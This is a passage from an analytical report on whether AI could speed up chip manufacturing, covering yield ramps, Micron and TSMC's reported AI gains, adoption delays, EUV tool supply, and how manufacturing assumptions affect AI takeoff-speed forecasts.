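Learning by doing also complicates estimates of *r*, the models' return to research. Davidson attributes all growth in FLOP per dollar to research spending, while the learning curve explains falling costs by production experience. Research spending and production grew together for decades, so both estimates may count some of the same progress. If production experience caused part of that progress, *r* overstates what extra researchers can achieve, because AI researchers don't add to the number of wafers a fab has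 made.

Hatch and Mowery (1998) provide the best reason to think that AI could still help a great deal. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, they found that yields rise because engineers deliberately work on them, not simply because the fab makes more wafers. Engineers were also scarce, so introducing a new process drew them away from older ones and hurt learning on those processes. Some knowledge was lost when a process moved from development to manufacturing, because that knowledge applied only at the site where engineers had developed the process. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when the development and manufacturing sites were close together and used the same equipment.

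On this view, fabs need both wafers and analysis to raise yield, and they have sometimes had more wafers than their engineers could learn from. AI would be most valuable at those times.

### What AI could change in a ramp

AI could get more information out of each wafer. Engineers can check only a small sample of the images and sensor readings that a fab collects, while software can go through nearly all of them. In the formula, learning twice as much from each wafer is the same as doubling *E*. Costs would be 20% lower than otherwise at every stage, but each later doubling of output would still cut them by only 20%. A higher learning rate would lower costs much more over time. After five doublings, costs would be about half as high with a rate of 30% as with a rate of 20%.

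A fab could also start with more knowledge, and so need fewer wafers to reach a given yield. Much of what engineers learn about a process stays in their heads or in the records of one site. An AI system with access to records from earlier nodes and from the development team might preserve more of it. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over only weakly from one generation of memory chips to the next, which leaves room for improvement unless the generations differed so much that old lessons no longer applied.

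The third possibility is to shorten the time between finding a fault and confirming the fix. When engineers correct a step during a ramp, wafers are already waiting to go through it and need only the remaining steps. If a wafer spends 17 weeks in the fab and the fault is equally likely to be anywhere along the way, the wait for finished chips averages 8.5 weeks. Suppose engineers need four weeks of analysis before each correction, as in the earlier example about process development. A round then takes 12.5 weeks on average, and instant analysis would shorten it by about a third, compared with about a fifth in process development, where each round was a full run. If each correction depended on the one before, instant analysis would shorten a 12-month ramp to a little over eight months.

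Cutting the yield ramp from 12 months to nine is therefore plausible, at least in theory. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips, and its yield rises in a straight line from 20% to 67%. With a 12-month ramp, it makes 3.13 million working chips in the first year. With a nine-month ramp, it averages the same yield during the ramp, then runs at 67% for three months, and makes 3.56 million. The extra 420,000 chips are about one month's output at 67% yield.

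| Scenario | Working chips in the first year | Working chips in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month ramp to 67% | 3.13 million | 22.4 million |
| 9-month ramp to 67% | 3.56 million (+14%) | 22.9 million (+2%) |
| 67% from the first day | 4.82 million (+54%) | 24.1 million (+8%) |
| 12-month ramp to 82% | 3.67 million (+17%) | 27.3 million (+22%) |

Over five years, an AI that eliminated the ramp would add only 8% to output, while one that left the ramp at 12 months but halved the final defect density would add 22%. Ramp speed matters more than the five-year figures suggest if the newest chips are worth the most, or if the fab would otherwise hold back wafers until yield improved. But a forecast based only on ramp time leaves out the potentially larger benefit of a lower final defect density.

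If faster ramps brought every new chip to customers three months earlier, FLOP per dollar at any date would be about 6% higher, assuming 28% growth a year. FLOP per dollar would grow faster only if new nodes also came more often. TSMC started volume production of its 3 nm process in 2022 and its 2 nm process in 2025, according to its 2025 annual report. If the next node couldn't start until the last ramp had ended, saving three months on each ramp would shorten that three-year gap and make new nodes come 9% more often.

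However, TSMC doesn't wait until it has finished raising one process's yield to develop the next. During 2025, some of its engineers were raising the yield of the 2 nm process while others were developing its successors, A16 and A14. A shorter ramp might still help the next node by freeing experienced engineers to work on it, which would be consistent with the shortage that Hatch and Mowery describe. This would help less if AI could already do most of the engineers' work.

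### What Micron and TSMC report

Micron, an American memory chip maker, has published some of the largest figures. *Smart manufacturing at Micron* (Combe, 2025), a case study from the company's marketing department, reports that AI helped halve the time to market for new products and the amount of scrap. It also reports 4% higher tool availability and savings of a million working hours a year. The figures come from Micron's internal data for 2016 to 2025.

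Time to market is not the same as the length of the yield ramp, because it can also include design, customer approval and other work before volume production. Combe says that Micron's latest products reached mature yields faster than previous generations, which is the most relevant claim here, but gives no number. If the halving of time to market was spread evenly over nine years, it was an improvement of about 7% a year.

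An earlier presentation, Chavet's *The Role of AI in Manufacturing* (2023), is more specific about the ramp, reporting that Micron's operations in Singapore cut the ramp-up time for new products by 50%. General AI agents could hardly have contributed by September 2023, so the improvement must have come from older kinds of automation and machine learning. The 50% in the 2025 case study may partly describe the same improvement.

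TSMC's figure is much smaller and measures fab productivity instead. On the company's January 2026 earnings call, Wei said AI had improved it by "1% or 2%". He gave no baseline or period, and did not mention yield in connection with AI. A fab making an 8.14 cm² chip at 67% yield could get the same 2% increase in output by cutting its defect density by about 5%.

TSMC also says that AI helps with yield. Its web page *Engineering Performance Optimization* credits intelligent process control with "remarkable results in yield improvement". In its 2024 annual report, the company says AI systems detect and classify faults and keep tools and processes stable. In *Quality and Me (Part I)*, Baudin, who worked in the industry until the 1990s, sees these methods as a more powerful continuation of what chipmakers were doing 30 years ago. If so, the historical learning rates already include decades of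 benefits from similar software, and AI would have to help more than that software did to raise those rates.

| Company | Measure | Reported result | Baseline and period | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Time to market | Down 50% | Internal data, 2016–2025 | None |
| Micron | Scrap | Down 50% | Internal data, 2016–2025 | None |
| Micron | Tool availability | Up 4% | Internal data, 2016–2025 | None |
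| Micron | Time to mature yield | Shorter, no figure | Previous product generations | None |
| TSMC | Fab productivity | Up 1–2% | No baseline or period | None |

Most of these results could occur even if ramps took just as long. Higher tool availability lets a fab process more wafers if those tools were limiting output. The gain from reducing scrap depends on how many wafers the fab was scrapping. If it scrapped 2%, halving that would add only about 1% to output.

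Faster fault detection is more closely connected to the yield ramp. Micron's wafers go through about 1,500 steps, and its image software can raise an alert seconds after a camera takes a picture. In a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, a faulty tool unnoticed for two weeks can damage more than 4,500 wafers, while one caught within a day damages about 330. Catching faults early saves a great deal of money, and it speeds up learning because engineers hear about the fault long before the finished chips fail their tests.

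In the process Combe describes, AI sorts millions of defects into types, and engineers then have to trace the causes. Sorting defects can shorten the search, but the yield ramp may be only slightly shorter if finding causes or testing fixes takes most of the time.

### Why ramp times can't isolate AI's effect

The obvious test is to compare recent ramps with older ones, but chipmakers rarely publish their yields. TSMC's 2 nm process entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025 with what Wei called "good yield", and the company expected a faster ramp in 2026. "Good" could describe a wide range of defect densities.

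Even the word "ramp" has several meanings. On the January call, Wei said that a customer's product takes one to two years to ramp up after approval. A few months later, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, he said that ramping up production takes two to three years after a fab is built. Both periods include growth in production as well as yield, so neither measures how long yield takes to mature.

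Profit margins are another possible guide to how fast yield improves, because low yield raises the cost of each working chip. TSMC expects the gross margin of its 3 nm process to reach the company average in 2026, about four years after volume production began. But margins also depend on wafer prices, the cost of equipment and how full the fabs are. The company average has also been rising, which makes it harder for a new process to reach.

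Chip yields improved greatly before modern AI. Irwin and Klenow cite an estimate that yields on one early memory chip were about 2% when American and Japanese firms began making it in 1978, and that four years later they had reached 26% for the American firms and 39% for the Japanese firms. In 2005–2008, buyers reported yields above 75% for 89% of their orders from Taiwan, according to survey data in Goldberg and colleagues. The two sets of figures cover different kinds of chip, and the first comes from a model, but AI agents can't explain a difference of that size.

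The same survey shows why it is hard to compare fabs by yield. Every Chinese order had a yield above 75%, so China appeared to do better than Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this was because China mostly made older kinds of chip, while Taiwan was making the newest. A chipmaker that took on harder processes with the help of AI could likewise have lower yields than a competitor that didn't use AI.

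Successive nodes at the same company differ too. TSMC's 2 nm process is its first to use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon. The speed of its ramp might reflect how difficult the new structure was or how well TSMC had prepared. Toolmakers also improve their machines between nodes, and customers may order larger or smaller chips.

A further problem is that demand for AI chips can speed up a fab's ramp even if the fab uses no AI. If customers order twice as many wafers in the first year of a new node as they did for the last one, the fab gains experience twice as fast. With a learning rate of 20%, its costs at the end of that year would be 20% lower than with the old volume.

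TSMC's fab in Arizona is the closest thing to a comparison group. It began high-volume production in late 2024, and by January 2026 Wei said its defect density was almost equal to that in Taiwan. This is good evidence that TSMC can now transfer a process overseas without a lasting loss of yield, which was a serious difficulty in Hatch and Mowery's study. But we can't learn much about AI's effect from comparing the two sites, because TSMC did not keep AI out of either one.

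Chipmakers could measure AI's effect on yield learning themselves. A company that runs the same process in several fabs, as TSMC does with 2 nm in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, could introduce an AI system in one fab before the others. It could compare how quickly defect density fell per thousand wafers at each fab, which would remove much of the effect of demand. Repeating the test with other systems and nodes would help separate the AI's effect from the skill of a particular team. A company might hesitate to withhold a useful tool from a multibillion-dollar fab, but companies already stagger the introduction of new software. Outsiders might never see the results, because they would be commercially valuable.

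### Whether general AI agents could do more

The results so far come mostly from narrow systems, each handling one task, such as classifying images of defects, detecting unusual sounds from a pump or adjusting a machine's settings. People connect the findings, decide which problem to tackle and plan the next change. An AI agent that could also do this work would remove a different constraint, so the 1–2% that Wei reported may be a poor guide to its effects.

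There is good reason to expect more from such agents, because a fab always has more possible faults than its experienced engineers can investigate. Agents could pursue hundreds of explanations at once, check each against maintenance records and measurements, and write down what they learned for the next node. They could also keep working on older processes when people moved to a new one. Hatch and Mowery found that learning suffered at these points.

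Micron already describes agents as part of its strategy, but its figures cover a decade in which simpler software must have produced most of the improvement. SEMICON Taiwan's *Micron's AI Transformation Journey* likewise presents the company's use of AI as ten years of gradual change. A sudden improvement after fabs adopted agents would be stronger evidence of the agents' effect than the total for the decade.

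Agents would probably help most when the cause of a yield problem is already in the data but nobody has had time to find it. They would help less when the sensors missed the cause, or when engineers had to wait for more finished wafers to confirm a fix. Nobody outside the chipmakers knows how many yield problems are of each kind. If most are of the first kind, ramps could become several months shorter within a node or two, and final yields could rise too. For a large chip already at 44% yield, however, all these gains together could raise yield by at most a factor of 2.3.

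## Adoption delays and the supply of tools and fabs

A better chip design or process does little for AI until fabs use it in volume. Some improvements need only a new set of masks, while others need new machines or a new building. Models of AI-driven hardware progress usually represent the time this takes as a single delay. They treat growth in the number of chips separately, with its own growth rate or cost.

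### How long an improvement takes to arrive

The Full Takeoff Model has an optional lag between designing a better chip and starting to manufacture it. Davidson puts the lag at about one year, averaging across improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. Forethought gives separate estimates of many months for new technology in existing fabs and years for new fabs.

The main delay in adopting a new chip design is the wait for its wafers, but changing a fab's tools takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, because the equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive and the chipmaker must then install it and raise the yield. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits.

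| What has to change | What takes the time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | One pass through the fab, then packaging and testing | 14–20 weeks for the wafers |
| Volume of an approved product | Growth in orders, output and yield | 1–2 years, according to TSMC's chief executive |
| Tools in an existing fab | Delivery, installation and yield ramp | About 2 years |
| The fab itself | Permits, construction, installation and yield ramp | 4–5 years |

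An average adoption delay of one year is plausible only if most improvements don't need new fabs. If a design change takes four months and a new fab takes 4.5 years, the average is one year when 16% of improvements need a new fab and the rest are design changes. If the slower improvements need only new tools, which take two years, the average is one year when 40% of improvements need them. Davidson agrees that the delay could be longer if toolmakers first had to build factories of their own.

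If AI suddenly sped up chip research, the design improvements would reach customers within months, but some of the process improvements would take years. A model that applies an average delay of one year to both would show the design gains too late and the slower process gains too early.

The newest lithography machines show how long chipmakers can take to adopt a major new tool. High NA EUV tools collect light over a wider range of angles than standard EUV tools, so they can print finer features. ASML shipped the first one to Intel in December 2023. By July 2026, about two and a half years later, Intel was using the technology in high-volume production of some of its Panther Lake processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel used it only for certain layers, and yields matched those from standard EUV tools.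 Intel had also approved the standard tools for those layers, so it could still make the same processors without High NA.

New chips provide only a small share of the world's computing power when their production starts. In one estimate, Davidson assumes that the chips in use equal two years of production. If fabs switched all their output to a chip *k* times as fast, the new chips would match the computing power of the old ones after 2/*k* years. That is a year for a chip twice as fast and about ten weeks for one ten times as fast. If only a tenth of production could switch, perhaps because the process ran in a single new fab, matching the old chips' computing power would take ten times as long.

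### The limit a delay puts on growth

A delay slows a feedback loop in which AI helps improve chips, because AI needs the chips from one round to do the research for the next. It doesn't slow progress by human researchers. If chips improve by 28% a year and reach customers a year late, customers are always a year behind, but their chips still improve by 28% a year.

Suppose that each round multiplies capability by at most *k* and takes at least *L* years. There is time for at most *t*/*L* rounds in *t* years, so capability grows by at most

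k^(t/L) = e^(t × ln(k)/L).

The growth rate therefore can't exceed ln(*k*)/*L*. The table converts this limit into the largest possible improvement per year.

| Improvement per round | 4-month delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 4.5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 2× | 8× | 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10× | 3.2× | 1.7× |

Even if a new round starts every month, the research behind each new chip runs on chips at least *L* years older, so capability still can't be more than *k* times what it was *L* years earlier.

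The limit depends on *k* as well as on the delay, and *k* could be large. If the return to hardware research is 5.2, a tenfold improvement requires 56% more cumulative research. If the industry has accumulated 20 years of research at its current pace, that is about 11 more years of work, which enough AI researchers might finish during a one-year wait. With the return of 1.7 calculated earlier for process research alone, a tenfold improvement would take 57 years of work. The AI researchers would have to do this work with the old chips and whatever test wafers the fab produced during the wait.

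A loop with a fixed delay can keep accelerating only if each round brings a larger improvement than the last, and physical limits eventually prevent that. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current kind of technology, and about a million-fold if they approached a basic limit on the energy needed for computation. With a one-year delay per round, a 100-fold improvement would take at least two years if each round brought a tenfold improvement, and nearly seven if each brought a twofold one. Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays too. Shorter delays would allow faster progress, but AI would need to speed up the delivery of tools and the passage of wafers through fabs as well as research.

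### Davidson's estimate of growth in chip production

The number of chips can grow even if their quality stays the same. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how quickly production could expand after governments and investors recognise AI's economic potential, when factories rather than money would limit output. Davidson found no close precedent, so he based the estimate on an average of three loose ones.

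| Precedent | Observed growth a year | Range taken from it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | 14% in 2011–21, 29% in 2019–21 | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Time to build a fab | 2–5 years, or 14–35% if fabs double in that time | 10–25% | 17.5% |

The midpoints average about 22%, continuously compounded, which is about 25% more chips each year. Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

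Davidson acknowledges that each precedent has a weakness. TSMC could grow partly by taking customers and experts from its rivals, which the whole industry can't do. Its workforce also grew by only 8% a year, too slowly to sustain 30% growth in output for long. Wartime governments converted existing factories to make munitions, but nobody can convert a car plant into a leading-edge fab. The calculation from building times assumes the staff of every existing fab can help set up another while training people to run it, an assumption Davidson calls aggressive. With Epoch AI's figure of four to five years per fab, the same calculation gives growth of only 14–17% a year.

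In the model, AI speeds up chip production only as much as it speeds up the world economy. If AI raises world output growth from 3% to 5%, growth in chip production rises from 22% to 24%. Davidson calls this conservative, because companies would probably direct AI towards fabs long before most other industries. The model includes this prioritization for hardware research, but not for manufacturing.

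In the simple version of the equations, AI raises the growth rate of chip production by half the product of the automated share of cognitive tasks and the growth rate of AI's computing power. If that power grows by 100% a year, AI adds 22 percentage points when it has automated about 45% of tasks, which doubles the growth rate of chip production. With full automation it adds 50 points, and production doubles in slightly less than a year. The assumption is conservative about where AI is used but optimistic about timing, because chip production grows with the rest of the economy without waiting the several years it takes to build a fab. The full simulation includes bottlenecks that reduce the effect.

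### Robots that build robots

Forethought is much more optimistic about expansion in the long run. Unlike research, building copies of a factory doesn't get harder each time. If robots can build more robots and all the equipment for making chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. The return to doubling inputs is then 1, which gives steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots raises the return above 1, and growth accelerates. Scarce raw materials could lower the return, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. It puts the chance that the chip production loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 80%, higher than for software or chip technology.

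Forethought's argument works if robots can make everything a fab needs, including the mirrors, lasers and materials that go into an EUV tool. Until they can, the scarcest input limits how fast chip output can grow. If the number of robots doubled while the supply of EUV tools rose by 30%, output of the most advanced chips would rise by about 30%.

A return above 1 also doesn't determine how quickly the loop starts. Suppose the first doubling of fabs takes 4.5 years. A 32-fold expansion then takes about 18 years if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, or a little under nine if each takes half as long as the one before. Growth accelerates in both cases but looks slow for the first few years.

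Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. This shows that no law of physics requires computing machinery to take years to reproduce, although a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. Forethought also estimates that energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production. These are good reasons not to treat today's building times as permanent, but they don't help much in predicting the next few years.

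### Adjustment costs in GATE

*GATE* represents the difficulty of rapid expansion as an extra cost. Economists call this an adjustment cost, and a common textbook version is

total cost = I + (c/2) × I²/K.

Here *I* is the ordinary cost of the capacity added in a year, *K* is the value of existing capacity, and *c* sets the extra cost of expanding quickly. If *c* is 2, for example, expanding capacity by 20% in a year costs 20% more than the ordinary price, doubling it costs twice the ordinary price, and adding ten times the existing capacity costs 11 times the ordinary price. Fast expansion becomes very expensive, but a planner with enough money can expand at any speed.

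Companies do buy speed in this way, by paying for overtime, outbidding other customers, or starting work before the plans are final. According to Epoch AI, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years. But a chipmaker that pays double for a lithography tool may still wait a year for it. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* doesn't explicitly represent most delays of this kind. It also doubts the model's conclusion that investing $25 trillion in AI today would be optimal.

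Representing a delay as an extra cost works better over long periods than short ones. Over 20 years, extra spending can pay for training engineers, building toolmakers' factories and setting up new suppliers, but most of the tools that a fab could install within two years are already on order.

### How many EUV tools ASML can supply

ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV tools in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the annual total to about 110 tools. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company intended to expand without building new cleanrooms.

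By October, ASML expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

New tools add to the ones already in fabs, so if the supply of new tools stayed constant, capacity would grow by a smaller percentage each year. If fabs had 300 EUV tools at the start of 2026, a round number assumed here, ASML's July plans would increase the total by 22% in 2026, 23% in 2027 and 24% in 2028. If ASML kept making 65 a year, growth would fall to 15% by 2028. The planned growth is close to Davidson's estimate of 25% a year, but it comes from demand for AI chips and doesn't depend on AI doing any of the work.

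The total number of machines ASML sells is a misleading measure of supply to leading-edge fabs, because a fall in sales of cheaper machines can hide growth in the ones those fabs need. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems in 2025, down from 380 in 2024, and most of them were not EUV tools. Over the same period, its total sales, which include service and upgrades, rose from €28.3 billion to €32.7 billion.

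Fabs can also get more from the tools they have. ASML's service and upgrade business brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Evertiq reports strong demand for upgrades that raise productivity. An upgrade that let each of 300 tools process 10% more wafers would add as much capacity as 30 new tools, nearly half of ASML's output for 2026. Upgrades are probably the fastest way for AI to relax the EUV limit, since fabs can install better control software without waiting for new machines.

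ASML can't ship 30% more machines unless its specialised suppliers also expand or have spare capacity. One of them, Carl Zeiss SMT, makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV tools, and polishing and measuring those mirrors is slow, precise work. AI that improved only ASML's own operations might leave the company with unfinished machines that lack mirrors.

### EUV tools per gigawatt

AI companies often describe data centres by the electrical power they use. Longport reports an estimate that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. According to the estimate, those wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures, equivalent to the work of 3.5 EUV tools. This implies that each tool makes about 65 exposures an hour, around the clock, for a year.

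A tool can do the same work every year, so on these figures 65 new tools would let the industry make about 19 more gigawatts of Rubin chips each year, and 110 new tools about 31 more. These are upper limits, because phones, ordinary processors and other memory also need EUV tools. Better chip design would add computing capacity without any new tools. Doubling the computing that chips do with the same wafers would add as much capacity as doubling the EUV tools.

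In the same estimate, the 3.5 tools cost about $1.2 billion and the data centre about $50 billion. Even if ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost only 2.4% more. AI companies can therefore afford to pay far more for EUV capacity, yet ASML still expects a shortage in 2027 and 2028. A delay explains this shortage more easily than a cost that money can overcome.

ASML might also be expanding cautiously because it fears that demand will fall before new investments pay off. If so, a government or a group of AI companies could speed up expansion by guaranteeing orders for many years. This would raise supply more in the late 2020s than in the next two years, since suppliers would still need time to add equipment and train people.

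### Why larger expansions take longer

Epoch AI argues that AI companies wait longer for computing when they build on a larger scale. A company that spends up to about $1 billion on computing can buy existing chips within about half a year. To supply around $30 billion of computing, chipmakers may need to upgrade fabs, and for around $300 billion they may need to build new ones. Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it, though the same article also gives a figure of eight months.

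Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, whose stock of computing was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer waits to delay this until about 2035. That estimate assumes that the delays accumulate. If each tenfold expansion instead took one year longer than it would have at the old pace, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2032.

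A new fab needs time for permits as well as construction. American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, and TSMC expected about three for its site in Arizona. Federal environmental reviews took another four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now. Chipmakers can shorten the process by seeking permits before they have all the money, or by putting up a building before they have ordered every tool. AI could prepare the permit applications and plan the construction, but officials would still have to approve the applications and builders would have to construct the fab.

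### Where the recent growth came from

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Fabs have not expanded nearly that fast. The industry association SEMI projects that capacity for processes at 7 nm and below will grow 14% a year. The rest of the growth in computing power must come mainly from better chips and from wafers that fabs used to devote to other products.

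Dally credits a doubling of performance between Nvidia's H100 and B200 to shorter numbers and another doubling to using twice as much silicon. Leaving both out, performance rose by only roughly 1.2 times over about two years, or 10% a year. By a more generous measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. That figure includes changes in price and in the mix of chips sold, so it probably overstates the gain per wafer.

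| Source of growth in a year | Low estimate of chip improvement | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per wafer | 1.10× | 1.49× |
| More leading-edge wafers | 1.14× | 1.14× |
| Larger share of those wafers for AI | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| Total | 2.5× | 2.5× |

The figure for AI's share is what remains after accounting for chip improvement and new capacity, so it also includes any errors in those estimates and any gains from higher yield. Measured in doublings, reallocated wafers account for about 40% of the growth even with the high estimate of chip improvement, and three-quarters with the low one. New capacity accounts for only about a seventh in either case.

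Chipmakers can't keep reallocating wafers to AI chips for long. If AI chips took a fifth of leading-edge wafers and their share grew by half each year, they would take all of them after about four years, or a little over two if their share doubled each year. Without other changes, growth in computing power would then fall to between 1.25-fold and 1.7-fold a year. A forecast that extends the recent 2.5-fold growth therefore assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that chip design or fab expansion will speed up before the spare wafers run out.

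### A fab engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung fab in the United States estimated how much faster chip manufacturing capacity would grow if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer expects growth in leading-edge capacity to rise from 14% a year to 17–18% over the following two to three years, and growth for all chips to rise from 7% to 8.4–9.1%. Both ranges come from raising the starting growth rate by 20–30%, not from simulating a fab, and the engineer calls the result a guess.

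The effect on the total would be modest. After three years, leading-edge capacity would be 8–11% larger than it would have been otherwise.

The engineer's reasons are more useful than the percentages. AI could take over planning, fault analysis and technician training, but concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, new equipment needs weeks or months of testing, and wafers still take months to finish. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would make little difference because leading-edge fabs already automate almost everything except maintenance and repair.

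The estimate gives two incompatible figures for EUV production, about 65 tools a quarter and about 65 a year. ASML's reports show that the yearly figure is right. The company sold 67 new lithography systems in the first quarter of 2026 and 86 in the second, but those totals include every type of lithography machine. The correction strengthens the engineer's case, because it means ASML produces only a fourth as many EUV tools as the quarterly figure implies.

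There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. ASML's planned expansion suggests that demand could push growth above 17–18% even without more capable AI. The engineer also applies one percentage to the whole industry, although the effect could be much larger for upgrades to existing tools than for new buildings. An AI that could do all digital work would also do it for ASML's suppliers, construction firms and permit offices, so it could shorten many delays at once.

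These objections are more serious for the long run than for the period the engineer's estimate covers. A fab that opens within two to three years is probably already under construction, and most of its tools are on order. The estimate is therefore compatible with Forethought's view that production will eventually accelerate.

The engineer would see it as evidence of a much larger effect from AI if ASML, with AI's help, went from about 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years. The company's July plans would take it to about 110 in 2028, an increase of roughly 70%.

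### AI in tool assembly and fab construction

ASML's chief financial officer says in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that a language model from the French company Mistral AI supports software coding and plays "a pivotal role" in developing ASML's machines. ASML bought a stake of about 11% in Mistral in 2025. According to I-Connect007, ASML also wants to build AI into its products to make its tools more productive and raise customers' yields. Neither statement is about how long ASML takes to assemble its tools.

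The plan to expand without new cleanrooms is more relevant to assembly. If the existing cleanrooms are already full, then to make 30% more tools, each tool must occupy its space for 23% less time. A second 30% increase would bring the reduction to 41%. ASML could achieve this by moving work to suppliers, adding shifts, or testing parts before they arrive, so faster assembly would not by itself be evidence that AI had helped. ASML might also have had unused cleanroom space.

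Faster assembly would increase the supply of tools more than it would shorten the wait for each one. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes four to five months. Halving that would shorten a two-year fab upgrade by only about two months, but the same cleanrooms could then produce twice as many tools a year if suppliers could deliver twice as many parts.

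## How far takeoff forecasts depend on the manufacturing assumptions

Long waits for fabs and lithography tools slow AI progress only if that progress needs new chips. Manufacturing assumptions therefore hardly affect a forecast of what better software could do with existing chips, but they can determine the result of a forecast that relies on better chips or more of them. The forecast's end date also matters, because a process improvement that takes three years to reach customers can't speed up progress in the next two.

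### One calculation with two sets of assumptions

Davidson's equations give a quick estimate of how fast hardware would improve just after AI took over the cognitive work:

initial growth of FLOP per dollar = r × 5.4% × m

Here 5.4% is the yearly growth of cumulative research before AI takes over, and *m* is the multiple by which AI raises annual research. When *r* is 5.2 and *m* is 1, the formula gives the historical rate of 28% a year.

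An optimistic forecaster might keep 5.2, the return to all hardware research, and set *m* at 11. A cautious one might use 1.7, the rough return to process research alone, and set *m* at 3.3. Both values of *m* are upper limits on what unlimited AI labour could achieve with today's equipment, under different assumptions about how easily thinking can replace experiments.

| r | m | Initial growth a year | Doubling time at that pace |
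|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 11 | 309% | 2.7 months |
| 5.2 | 3.3 | 93% | 9 months |
| 1.7 | 11 | 101% | 8 months |
| 1.7 | 3.3 | 30% | 2.3 years |

The optimistic case is ten times as fast as the cautious one, and the two assumptions contribute about equally to the gap.

The pace then falls, because cumulative research grows while annual research stays at its ceiling. In the optimistic case, the first doubling takes 2.9 months, and each later one takes 14% longer than the one before. In the cautious case, the first takes 2.8 years, and each later one takes 50% longer. After five years, FLOP per dollar would be about 1,300 times higher in the optimistic case and three times higher in the cautious one. Physical limits would probably prevent the optimistic result, since in less than two and a half years it would use up the 100-fold improvement that Forethought allows for current chip technology.

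Neither case includes the adoption delay or the supply of tools. In the optimistic case, FLOP per dollar doubles in less time than an advanced wafer spends in the fab, so the AI researchers would still be running on old chips when their next improvement was ready. If we add a one-year delay to the optimistic case, customers would get the first doubling after 15 months. If we add a two-year change of tools to the cautious case, they would get it after almost five years. These additions reduce the ratio between the two cases from ten to four.

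The cautious case also covers only process improvement, but chip designers would keep working in the meantime. If process research accounts for 1.7 of the overall return of 5.2, design accounts for the other 3.5. With *m* at 11 for design and 3.3 for process, FLOP per dollar would initially grow by 238% a year and double in 3.5 months. The cautious manufacturing assumptions therefore add less than a month to the first doubling. If process research instead accounts for 3.8, the estimate based on transistor density, doubling takes 5.5 months. This split is rough because the estimates come from different data, but it suggests that the manufacturing assumptions matter most after the design gains run out. Progress would then depend on process research alone, and doubling would take 1 to 2.3 years.

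Assumptions about duplicated effort could matter as much as any of these. Under *GATE*'s settings for duplicated effort, hardware progress rises from 27.5% a year to about 33% if research spending is multiplied by 3.3, and to about 38% if it is multiplied by 11. The choice between those multiples therefore matters little to a modeller who accepts the settings.

### Which assumptions matter most in the Full Takeoff Model

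The Full Takeoff Model measures AI progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. Takeoff is the time between 20% and full automation of these tasks. In 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, its median length was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

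Davidson also varied one assumption at a time. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the work, lists the seven that affected takeoff speed most. The top two are the amount of training needed for full automation and the gap between that amount and the amount needed for 20% automation. The third is the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the fourth is the return to software research. The return to hardware research, the adoption delay and the share of physical capital are not among the seven.

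A sensitivity test shows how much an assumption matters only over the range tested. The model's most cautious setting for the adoption delay is 2.5 years, its estimate of the time to build a new fab, whereas Epoch AI estimates that a leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build. Some of the seven assumptions also affect chip research, including the parallel research penalty and the sixth assumption, which sets how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.

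Hardware's low ranking still makes sense, because better chips account for only a small part of the growth in effective compute. A slide presentation of the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, splits that growth into three parts, which the table lists in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year.

| Source of growth | Last decade | During takeoff |
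|---|---|---|
| More spending on computing | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

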